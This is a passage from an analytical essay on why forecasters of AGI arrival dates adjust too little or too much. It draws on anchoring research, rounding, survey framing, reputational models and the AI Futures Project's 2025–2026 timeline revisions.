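A positive γ means that forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough. The weight on the anchor is γ ÷ (1 + γ). The algebra is the same as in Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test, with last month's figure in place of the previous forecast. In the 2007 version of their paper, Campbell and Sharpe used forecasts from the early 1990s to 2006 and found a significantly positive γ for eight of ten series. For consumer confidence, γ was 0.71, so last month's figure got about 40% of the weight. If the index was 100 last month and the evidence pointed to 110, the average forecast would be about 106. For retail sales, the weight was about 20%.

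Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, was one of the two exceptions. The average forecast was 0.2% a month in 117 of 176 months. Core inflation barely moved over the period, so repeating 0.2% was reasonable and not necessarily a sign of anchoring. Campbell and Sharpe considered the series poorly suited to their test.

Bond traders apparently corrected for the bias in advance. In the minutes after each release, interest rates moved in response to the unpredictable part of the forecast error, but not to the part that anchoring had made predictable. People who read AGI forecasts could correct for anchoring too if they knew how much weight a forecaster puts on the old date, but unlike traders, who have years of outcomes to learn from, they have none.

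Hess and Orbe (2013), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, dispute the finding. If forecasts were too close to last month's figure, moving them further from it should improve them, but Hess and Orbe found no improvement. They consider the bias an artefact of a test that fails when analysts use more information than it assumes. The bond market evidence is hard to reconcile with their view, because traders should have reacted to the whole forecast error if all of it had been news.

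AGI dates are more like repeated forecasts of a single event as it approaches. Nordhaus studied such forecasts of economic growth and found that a revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction. He concluded that forecasters "hold on to their prior view too long". His forecasters were anchored to their own earlier predictions, as an AGI forecaster might be, rather than to a published statistic, as Campbell and Sharpe's were.

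Other evidence seems to support small adjustments. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) examined a four-year tournament in which volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical events. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts, while less skilled ones tended to repeat their first judgment or make rare, large changes.

This result doesn't support someone who has moved an AGI date by only six months after a startling year. The forecasters who took small steps did better because their first forecasts were better, which left them less distance to cover. Small steps were also a good habit in that setting because people forecasting geopolitical events tend to move too much, by about 20% in Augenblick and Rabin's data. The result is also a correlation across forecasters who mostly received news in small pieces. If one piece of news warrants moving from 50% to 90%,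 a forecaster who moves five points a week to resemble the best forecasters will take eight weeks to get there, and their forecast will be predictably too low until then.

The benefit also came from making revisions that were both small and frequent. Many people publish an AGI date about once a year, so each revision has to cover a year's news. If a forecaster's estimate typically moves by a month each week, in a random direction, it should move by about seven months over a year, and more if the news mostly points one way. Someone who makes only a small revision once a year is more like the less skilled forecasters, who stood by their first judgment.

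### A model that gives 2027 and a forecaster who says 2030

With AGI dates, the new estimate usually exists only in the forecaster's head. Eli Lifland's April 2025 forecast is an exception, because he published both his models' output and his own date. He was forecasting the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two models. The first extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and gave Lifland a median of August 2027. The second forecasts when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. This model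 gave him a median of December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030.

The gap is the size anchoring would produce. In December 2024, Lifland put AGI in 2032, and in April he assumed that AGI would come a year after the superhuman coder. If he had assumed the same in December, his old date for the coder was 2031. That was about two and a half years from the estimate of the second model, which he trusted more (counting 2031 as the middle of that year), and he moved one year toward it. This gives a λ of about 0.6, higher than the 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

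The same arithmetic describes someone who deliberately gives the model 40% of the weight and his other beliefs 60%. Lifland had reasons of that kind. He doubted the model, and he also gave some weight to rules of thumb and other models that on the whole pointed to later dates.

His distrust turned out to be justified. In May 2025, after outside feedback, he changed the models, and their medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030. The largest correction was to how they handled diminishing returns to software research. The team later disclosed a coding error that had made one model's median about nine months too early. By May, the model he trusted more agreed with the date he had stated in April. But this shows only that the model was wrong, because a forecaster who was simply reluctant to leave an old number would have appeared equally correct.

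Comparing the forecasters helps a little, though it covers only three forecasts from people who worked on the same project. Nikola Jurkovic's two models both gave 2027, and he stated 2028. The professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who also contributed, got 2032 from the second model and stated 2033. All three stated dates were later than the dates from the models behind them, as one would expect if events outside the models, such as economic or political trouble, mostly cause delays. Anchoring would have pulled each forecaster towards a different old number.

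By January 2026, Lifland was using a new model, and his adjustments no longer all went the same way. He put Automated Coder (AC) about a year and a half later than the model did, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. He explained the second adjustment by saying that the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, so it made progress after AC too slow. Adjustments in opposite directions seem to rule out a simple attachment to late dates. But an old number could explain the TED-AI adjustment too, because it moved the model's median from around the middle of 2036 back to 2035, the date Lifland had been giving for AGI since November.

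On balance, the April gap looks more like justified distrust than anchoring, because Lifland gave reasons and the errors he suspected were real. It is impossible to tell how much his old date also contributed. It would have helped if, before running the models, he had written down what date he would give if they gave 2027 and if they gave 2033. If both answers had been close to 2030, the models would hardly have been influencing him. The group has since made part of this judgment explicit. For *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each forecaster assigned weights to three methods of dating AC, and the model combined them. A forecaster who distrusts one method can now give it less weight, which leaves less to an unexplained adjustment at the end.

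### Starting from a different number

The usual advice is to write down a fresh estimate before looking at the old one. The evidence for this is indirect. In anchoring experiments, people who never see the anchor give different answers from those who do, which is why Jacowitz and Kahneman used a calibration group. But a forecaster who has been saying 2040 for three years will remember that date without looking. A colleague who doesn't know the old date could make the estimate instead, although this is difficult to arrange if the date is well known.

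Warning people about anchoring probably doesn't help much. Epley and Gilovich reported that a warning made people adjust further from anchors they had generated themselves. FORRT's catalogue of replications, on its page for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists two attempts to repeat their work. One found evidence against the effect of the warning, and the other found that anchoring was robust but that warnings did not change it. Incentives for accuracy work better in the meta-analysis, despite Tversky and Kahneman's early result. But the work by Simmons and colleagues suggests that extra effort is of little use to people who don't know which way to adjust, and an AGI forecaster often doesn't know whether the old date was too early or too late.

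Forecasters could also begin with a part of the forecast other than their best estimate, because people who start there tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman cite studies in which ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time missed it about 30% of the time. If an AGI forecast were too narrow in the same way, an unchanged date would look more justified than it is, because the forecast would give little probability to the early years and so lose little as they passed.

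Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of changing the starting point on estimates of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values that they thought the true figure had only a 10% chance of exceeding, or of falling below. A second group saw the median of those values for each quantity and judged the odds, which should have been 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since events to which it gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average chance of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. A forecaster could therefore use both methods, naming the years by which AGI has a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving and separately judging the chance that it arrives by a few fixed years, and then look into any disagreement before settling on a median.

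Building the date from its parts is the most thorough way to avoid the old number, because few forecasters already have a figure in mind for how long AI will take to learn to handle a large codebase. Lifland preferred his second model partly because it estimated such gaps one by one instead of adjusting for all of them at once. The old date can still influence the result. *Timelines Forecast* acknowledges that its estimates rest heavily on intuition, and a forecaster who doesn't like the result can revise the inputs until the year looks familiar. Fixing the inputs before the first run would prevent that, and publishing the result next to one's own date, as Lifland did, lets readers ask for the reasons behind any difference.

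## Round years, fixed intervals and numbers supplied by the question

Without an earlier published AGI date to adjust from, some forecasters build a model, and others name a round year or a number of years away that sounds reasonable. Survey respondents may take their number from the question. Where the first date comes from also affects how it moves later.

### Round numbers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 170 people who replied could pick any single year from 2012 to 5000. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 2048 among those from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the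 most-cited AI authors. Three of the four medians end in zero, which would happen less than once in 250 tries if last digits were random. A smaller poll at a 2009 conference had produced medians of 2030, 2040 and 2045 for three milestones, and another in 2011 produced a median of 2050.

In three of the groups, the years for a 10% chance were 2022, 2023 and 2024, which look less round. But those years were ten or eleven years away when the groups answered, so some respondents may have rounded the number of years away instead of the calendar year.

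A median shows only the middle answer, so it is an indirect sign of rounding. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, plotted 95 individual published predictions of human-level AI and found a slight bump at 50 years ahead. A commenter who replotted the data noticed four predictions for 2200 and guessed that people had chosen that year because it was far away and a round number.

People round probabilities too. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of this in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans that includes questions about the percent chance of future events. Researchers usually take such answers at face value, but a person who rounds gives the same answer for a range of beliefs. Someone who always answers in multiples of ten and says 40% may mean anything from 35% to 45%.

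Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, followed the same survey from 2002 to 2014 and found that people's rounding habits were quite stable. About half rounded less near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. The median AGI date depends on the middle of the scale, where people tend to round most, so someone whose probability of AGI by 2040 has risen from 46% to 54% may say 50% both times.

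To see what rounding does to a series of dates, suppose a forecaster's fresh estimate moves two years earlier every year.

| Statement | Fresh estimate | Stated to the nearest five | Stated to the nearest ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2044 | 2045 | 2040 |
| 2 | 2042 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 3 | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 4 | 2038 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 5 | 2036 | 2035 | 2040 |
| 6 | 2034 | 2035 | 2030 |
| 7 | 2032 | 2030 | 2030 |

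A forecaster who rounds to the decade says 2040 five times and then 2030, although the underlying estimate moved by just two years between those statements. An observer might think the forecaster was stubborn and then panicked. Nordhaus's test would give a slope of −0.25, which suggests overreaction.

Rounding to the nearest ten years puts the stated date at most five years from the estimate, however much news there is. Partial adjustment leaves a gap proportional to the size of the news. But the two are hard to tell apart when the estimate is near a rounding boundary. A forecaster who estimates 2036 and says 2040 may be rounding, or may be repeating last year's answer.

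### Always the same distance away

Some people round the number of years until AGI instead of the calendar year. Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, is the joke that they always predict it thirty years away. In 1960, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) uses Platt's law, which says that forecasts put AGI about 30 years away whenever they are made, to mock a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Cotra had estimated the computation needed to train an AI as capable as a human, using comparisons with the brain and with evolution. Her median date was 2052, about 32 years away. In the essay's dialogue, a fictional Open Philanthropy replies that the same method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years. If so,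 the method gives a fixed date and Platt's law doesn't describe it. The Yudkowsky character answers that people will still be publishing such estimates, with AGI 30 years off, two years before the end of the world.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander was also uneasy that four of Cotra's six models gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though her estimates of one input spanned seventeen orders of magnitude. Metaculus had the same median as Cotra, and a survey of AI experts gave 2062. Alexander suggested that an optimist would see independent methods converging on the truth, while a pessimist would be suspicious of the agreement.

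By 2026 Alexander had a more ordinary explanation for the error. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he reports that Cotra had put progress in algorithms at about 30% a year, when it was about 200%. Her figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, which she had deliberately adjusted towards slower progress, and she had said she had thought about this part of the model least. Putting newer data into a later version of the model gives AGI in 2030. Thin data and too little time could explain her adjustment just as well as a feeling that AGI ought to be about 30 years away. Cotra also didn't keep repeating the interval. By 2022 her date was 2040, 18 years away, and Alexander puts the current range of serious discussion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

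The best-known test of the fixed interval, *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used the same 95 predictions, which went back to 1950. It reduced each to a single year, with Armstrong taking the midpoint of any range. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

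Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so an expert who gave an argument could count as a non-expert. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the claim nine years later.

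Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but the habit of saying "about twenty years" looks strongest among people who work on AGI and weak among outsiders. Selection probably explains some of this, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to publish a date. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s that included people regardless of whether they had a prediction to publicize. The most common answer was more than 50 years.

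The predictions also came from many different people, so they don't show that any one person kept repeating an interval. Someone who did would be implying a constant hazard rate. At the rate implied by a 20-year interval, the chance of no human-level AI between 1952 and 2012 would have been one in eight. A forecaster who was unsure of the rate should have lowered their estimate of it as those decades passed, and moved the date later by more than a year each year, unless evidence of progress offset the delay.

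### The same year for decades

Kurzweil's 2029 date goes back to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he reached it in a 2005 book by extrapolating technology trends to the point where computers could emulate a human brain. Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling it one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". At that time, he was predicting that a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning it would be mistaken for a person in conversation. He still gave 2029 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

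Kurzweil's "by 2029" sounds more like a deadline than a median. If it were a median, repeating it would commit him to a steeply rising hazard rate, averaging 2.3% a year from 1999 to 2029 and about 14% a year from 2024 to 2029. But if AI arrives when computing reaches a threshold, the hazard rate is close to zero until shortly before then, and he could repeat the year for as long as computing stayed on trend. Whether he should have moved the date would then depend on the trend and on whether the threshold was right.

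In 2009 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described his AGI forecast on his blog as a log-normal curve, which has a long tail on the late side, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. At the end of 2011 he left it unchanged and added that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", a remark quoted in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016). In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

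Legg's 2028 was originally a mean and was now a median. A log-normal curve with his original mean and mode has a median of about 2027, and removing the years that had passed by October 2023 moves that median to around the start of 2029. So his restated date was about a year earlier than his old curve would have given with no news. He could repeat 2028 for fourteen years with little supporting evidence from events because his curve was narrow and already implied a hazard rate that rose steeply in the 2020s. His record is therefore consistent, though people who regard the rise of large language models as strong evidence for earlier AGI might still say that he should have moved his date further.

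Critics have proposed the Maes–Garreau law as an explanation for fixed dates. Under this law, people predict that a technology will arrive just before they die, and since a person's expected year of death changes little, their forecast would barely change either. The evidence on AI predictions is against this. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The law also implies that older people should give much shorter intervals, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of only −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI.

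### Numbers in the question

AI Impacts has measured how a question's form affects the answers by randomly giving respondents different versions. In its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), half of the researchers received three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become that likely. The other half received three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability of HLMI within each.

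In the 2023 survey, researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The survey team weighted both versions equally to get the published figure of 24 years. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say that they don't know which version is more accurate.

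Anchoring could account for some of the gap, since being asked about 50 years could pull someone who was thinking of 15 toward a later date. People who are unsure may also use 50% to mean "no idea". *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use* describes bunching at 0%, 50% and 100% as a common feature of percent-chance answers. If an AI researcher with no real view writes 50% next to "20 years", their median date comes from the questionnaire.

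If the numbers in a question influence people's answers, they could also make results sticky across repeated surveys. AI Impacts asks about the same numbers of years ahead in each round, which would anchor answers to a fixed interval. Asking for the probability of AGI by 2040 every year would instead anchor them to a fixed date. Nobody has tested this directly. Researchers' answers shifted a lot between 2022 and 2023, although the wording barely changed, so any such effect is too weak to prevent large shifts.

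Earlier questions can supply a number too. Before AI Impacts asked researchers about full automation of labour (FAOL), it asked them when four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated. It also asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, and to give a date for that. Respondents had therefore just given a late date of their own when they reached the FAOL question. Grace and colleagues list this as one possible reason why the FAOL date is so much later than the HLMI date.

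The most extreme case concerns the risk of human extinction by 2100. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that people who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and included examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

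The second version changed both the format and the examples, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the example odds. Rounding probably contributed. On a percentage scale, someone who rounds to whole numbers can't give a nonzero answer below 1%, so one in a million becomes zero. Rounding affects a median AGI date less, because the median depends on where the cumulative probability passes 50%. It has a much larger effect on the stated chance of AGI within the next year or two, which many forecasters would put at a few percent or less.

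The institute has since faced a dispute about its own Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2025 it described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid, and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed rapid progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. One critic pointed out that the Metaculus median for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, later than the scenario assumed. Panellists had no slower option, so someone who expected much less progress had to choose "slow" anyway, and the label may have led panellists to treat this much progress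 as the minimum to expect.

One of the report's authors, speaking personally, replied that "best match" covers outcomes beyond both ends of the scale, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The author added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that some people had complained of the opposite problem, that the slow scenario had already happened. This reply explains how to answer the question but doesn't address anchoring, which also affects people who understand the question.

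The critics had more success with a separate complaint about how the institute reported the results. It had presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, but panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario. A panellist who is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should one who thinks 30% is only the most likely share. The institute changed the report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The author also said that the institute was testing how question framing affects the panel's answers. Giving a random half of the panellists a fourth, slower scenario would show how much their answers depend on where the scale starts.

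## What it costs to change a public date

A forecaster may revise an AGI date but keep the change private, because readers judge forecasters by how often and how far their dates change. Economists have modelled this choice since about 1990, mostly for managers and financial forecasters. Their models differ on whether concern for reputation makes people adjust too little.

### Reasons to keep quiet

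Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, consider a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information, since a strong response suggests that he has learned a lot. Later, a large change would also suggest that his earlier decisions were poor, so he becomes too reluctant to change his investments when new information arrives. This happens even if he isn't risk-averse. Among AGI forecasters, the same motive would lead newcomers to name dates further from the consensus than their evidence warrants, and then to revise them too little.

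Concern for reputation can also keep people's stated views close together. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy others and ignore substantial private information. In their model, good managers' information reflects the same truth and bad managers' information is noise, so agreeing with others makes a manager look good. A mistake also does less damage to a manager's reputation when others make it too, which Moreno de Barreda summarises as "share the blame" in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers in that model would herd even if good managers' information were no more alike than bad managers', except in degenerate cases.

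A forecaster who has publicly said 2040, like most others, but now privately expects AGI by 2030 might wait for others to move first so as to stay close to the crowd. If the crowd has moved its dates too far, the same motive leads a sceptic to move too far as well. Herding makes dates cluster and move together, but whether each one moves too little or too much depends on how the crowd moves.

Two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters have described being influenced by others. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He wrote in the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts that he had forgotten why, but that it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo wrote that surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested the extra speed programmers get from AI was doubling about every three and a half months. He used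 five months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With his other inputs to the group's simplest model, that choice puts AC about six months later. Neither case shows a concern for reputation, because copying colleagues who may know something you don't is a sensible way to learn, and outsiders can't tell it from copying them for cover.

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, give a condition for when it pays to repeat an old answer. There are two possible answers and two kinds of people. Strong types know the right answer from the start, while weak types get hints that may later turn out to conflict. A weak type whose latest hint contradicts their first answer repeats that answer anyway if

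α × β ≥ 1 − 2q

Here α is the share of strong types, β is how much the person cares about not looking weak, and q is the probability they now give to their first answer being right.

Suppose a forecaster said last year that AGI would arrive before 2035, and now thinks there is a 30% chance she was right. She gains 1 point for being right and loses 1 point if people take her for a weak forecaster (β = 1). Half of forecasters are strong (α = 0.5).

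| Choice | Expected value of being right | Expected reputational cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat "before 2035" | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Switch to "2035 or later" | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

If she repeats her answer, the audience learns nothing and still thinks there is a 50% chance that she is weak, because strong and weak forecasters are all repeating their answers. If she switches, the audience concludes that she is weak, since strong forecasters never need to switch. She therefore repeats an answer she thinks is probably wrong until she gives it less than a 25% chance of being right, and then she switches. The model therefore produces a delay followed by a complete change.

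The result depends on the audience thinking that a good forecaster never needs to change her answer. That might be reasonable when experts already know the answer, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and a good forecaster should revise her date as news comes in. An audience that understood this would have no reason to think less of her for changing it.

Evidence from professional forecasters counts against reputation as the main cause of their errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, noted that people who forecast the same thing repeatedly reveal something about their ability before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster who wants to look able should therefore shade forecasts towards the patterns typical of able forecasters. For example, if able forecasters know more at the start and so revise less, weaker ones should limit their revisions to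 match. Instead, forecasts were biased in directions typical of forecasters with large errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their reputational models and considered the result consistent with behavioural explanations, in which forecasters make psychological mistakes.

Their finding may not carry over to AGI. AGI forecasters have only the pattern of their statements, not the track record that economic forecasters soon build, so they are probably more tempted to make that pattern look good. But this might not lead to small revisions. Broer and Kohlhas found in *Forecaster Misbehavior* that individual forecasts of American GDP and inflation overreact to both public and private information. One explanation they examined is strategic diversification, in which forecasters gain by standing apart from their rivals. Someone who wants attention for an AGI date has the same reason to exaggerate.

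### How audiences judge a change of mind

Falk and Zimmermann also ran experiments to test whether people value consistency. In one, participants estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Thirty-two other participants each chose one of two estimators to do a third task, and earned money if that person did well. They saw only how far apart each candidate's two estimates were, and 75% chose the candidate whose estimates were closer together. Candidates whose estimates differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with about 22% for those whose estimates differed by more than 31.

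The estimators expected this. Their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a control group that principals would not judge. Anchoring alone can't explain the difference, because people in both groups had a first estimate in mind when they made the second.

The principals' preference was partly justified. In the control group, people whose two answers were close together also tended to be more accurate. This relationship disappeared in the group that expected to be judged, because everyone was trying to look consistent. The journal version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), also associates consistency with skill. But if AGI forecasters know that readers reward a steady date, a steady date is weak evidence of forecasting skill. AGI forecasters also learn new things between statements, whereas nothing relevant changed between the two texts in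 the experiment.

A second experiment tested the effect of committing to an answer. Participants estimated the number of peas in a bowl of 3,000 and received a useful hint, the average guess of an earlier group (2,615). Before getting the hint, some had written down an estimate and shown it to the experimenter. Their final answers were further from the hint than those of people who had only looked at the bowl, and they earned less. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to a wish to appear consistent. But producing a number could also have anchored them, so this experiment separates reputation from anchoring less well than the letter-counting one.

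Audiences may react differently when they can see why somebody changed their mind. John, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, studied 84 entrepreneurs pitching to investors, who sometimes challenged them with contradictory facts. Only 20 backed down, and their odds of reaching the final were nearly six times those of the entrepreneurs who held firm. This was a correlation, and better entrepreneurs may have been more willing to accept a correction.

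The researchers then ran an experiment in which 311 online participants read about an entrepreneur whose profit forecast left out labour costs. Those who read that he had corrected the forecast rated his intelligence 5.13 on a seven-point scale and his confidence 4.50. Those who read that he had insisted he was right rated his intelligence 3.97 and his confidence 5.65. Participants were also more willing to send him to the next round if he had corrected the forecast. In a further study, participants chose between two job candidates, one of whom had changed position in a debate when shown contrary facts. About 73% preferred that candidate as an engineer, but only 49% as a motivational speaker.

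The last study suggested that people hold firm to save face, since they were readier to back down when one person would see it than when many would. Other participants correctly predicted that backing down would make them look more intelligent and less confident, so they were not misjudging their audience. Harvard, where all four authors worked, later concluded that one of them, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Independent researchers should repeat these experiments before anyone relies on them heavily.

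The two sets of experiments are compatible. The principals saw only a gap between two numbers, while participants in the later studies saw a person respond to a fact. A reader who sees a headline giving an old AGI date and a new one is in the principals' position, and one who reads the forecaster's reasons is closer to the investors' position.

How readers judge someone who changes a public AGI date depends largely on whether they treat the date as a matter of fact. John and colleagues found that backing down makes a person look more intelligent only when the issue is factual, and that people who held firm on matters of opinion looked more intelligent. The arrival date of AGI is a factual question, but no available fact settles it, and readers who regard every date as a guess may see a revision as weakness.

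Sticking to a public date can also influence other forecasters. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to the fact that some AI company researchers were "doubling down" on early dates for automated AI research instead of walking them back. If those researchers are partly trying to save face, their firmness is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Damped forecasts of storms

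Weather offices have dealt with this problem for decades, because they forecast the same storm many times before it arrives. The US National Hurricane Center normally issues a new track every six hours. Its forecasters try to avoid what they call the windshield-wiper effect, in which the track swings back and forth as the computer models change. When the models shift, the forecasters often move the official track only part of the way and write that further adjustments may be necessary.

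This is deliberate partial adjustment, and it can improve accuracy because some of the errors in each model run cancel out when a forecaster averages the latest run with earlier ones. But a forecaster who only wants to avoid an embarrassing reversal will sometimes hold back sound information, and the track will creep in one direction over several forecasts. For AGI dates, averaging probably makes sense when an estimate swings between 2029 and 2036 with every AI model release, but not when it has moved steadily earlier for two years.

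In experiments published in 2020, Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn tested how inconsistent forecasts affect trust. Participants used snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools, and the forecasts either stayed consistent or changed as the day approached. Inconsistent forecasts reduced trust somewhat, but inaccurate ones reduced it more, and the researchers advised forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

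That advice is harder to follow for AGI. Someone who understates a change in a snow forecast is found out when the snow falls, but someone who does the same with an AGI date might not be found out for ten years. Until then, readers can penalise forecasters only for changing the date.

Reversals can also harm people who rely on a forecast. A town may evacuate and then return, or a student may leave university because AGI seems three years away and then hear that it is ten. But the student can also decide how much weight to give a new date. If the forecaster has already understated the change without saying so, the student may discount it a second time.

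### The January 2026 headlines

The AI Futures Project's experience shows the possible consequences of changing a public date. *AI 2027* had made its authors unusually well known, and Vice President JD Vance had read it. At the end of December 2025, the group published a new forecasting model that gave later dates than those it had published with *AI 2027*.

In the first week of January, the press reported Kokotajlo's later dates as a retreat. The Guardian said that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in an article the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described him as a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the end of humanity. HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of the Guardian's article, reported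 that AI would probably be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project published a correction the same month. It objected that the newspapers had compared the old modal date with the new model's output, and that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the group had once been confident of an AI milestone in 2027. Four newspapers had also presented the new dates as Kokotajlo's view, but they were the results for Lifland's settings, which the model's website showed by default. Kokotajlo's own median for AC at the time was late 2029, earlier than the early 2030s in the headlines.

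The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its new modal date or its old medians. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*, changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings, and published both forecasters' medians since 2018 with supporting quotations.

Kokotajlo had already made most of the change in public without such coverage. He had given the end of 2029 in August 2025 and "around 2030" in November, so his January date of December 2030 was at most about a year later than the dates he had given since August. The newspapers instead measured the change from the famous 2027. The remark HotNews quoted, about things going somewhat slower than in the scenario, came from a post he wrote in November.

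In April, the group moved its dates earlier and announced the change under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's was now around the middle of 2029, about a year later than his median when *AI 2027* appeared. They cited faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, results from newer models, and Kokotajlo's lower estimate of what AC would require. Anyone who had read only the January headlines would still have thought that he was moving his dates later.

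The case shows that changing a well-known date can bring misleading publicity and extra work, but it is much weaker evidence that these consequences influence forecasts. The group revised its dates in January despite the risk, and again three months later, so the coverage doesn't seem to have stopped it from publishing revisions. But the April change moved its dates closer to 2027, which an embarrassed forecaster might have welcomed. Moving to a later date, such as 2033, would have been a better test of whether the headlines influenced the group. Forecasters who fear this treatment may never publish a revision, so they would be missing from any history of published revisions.

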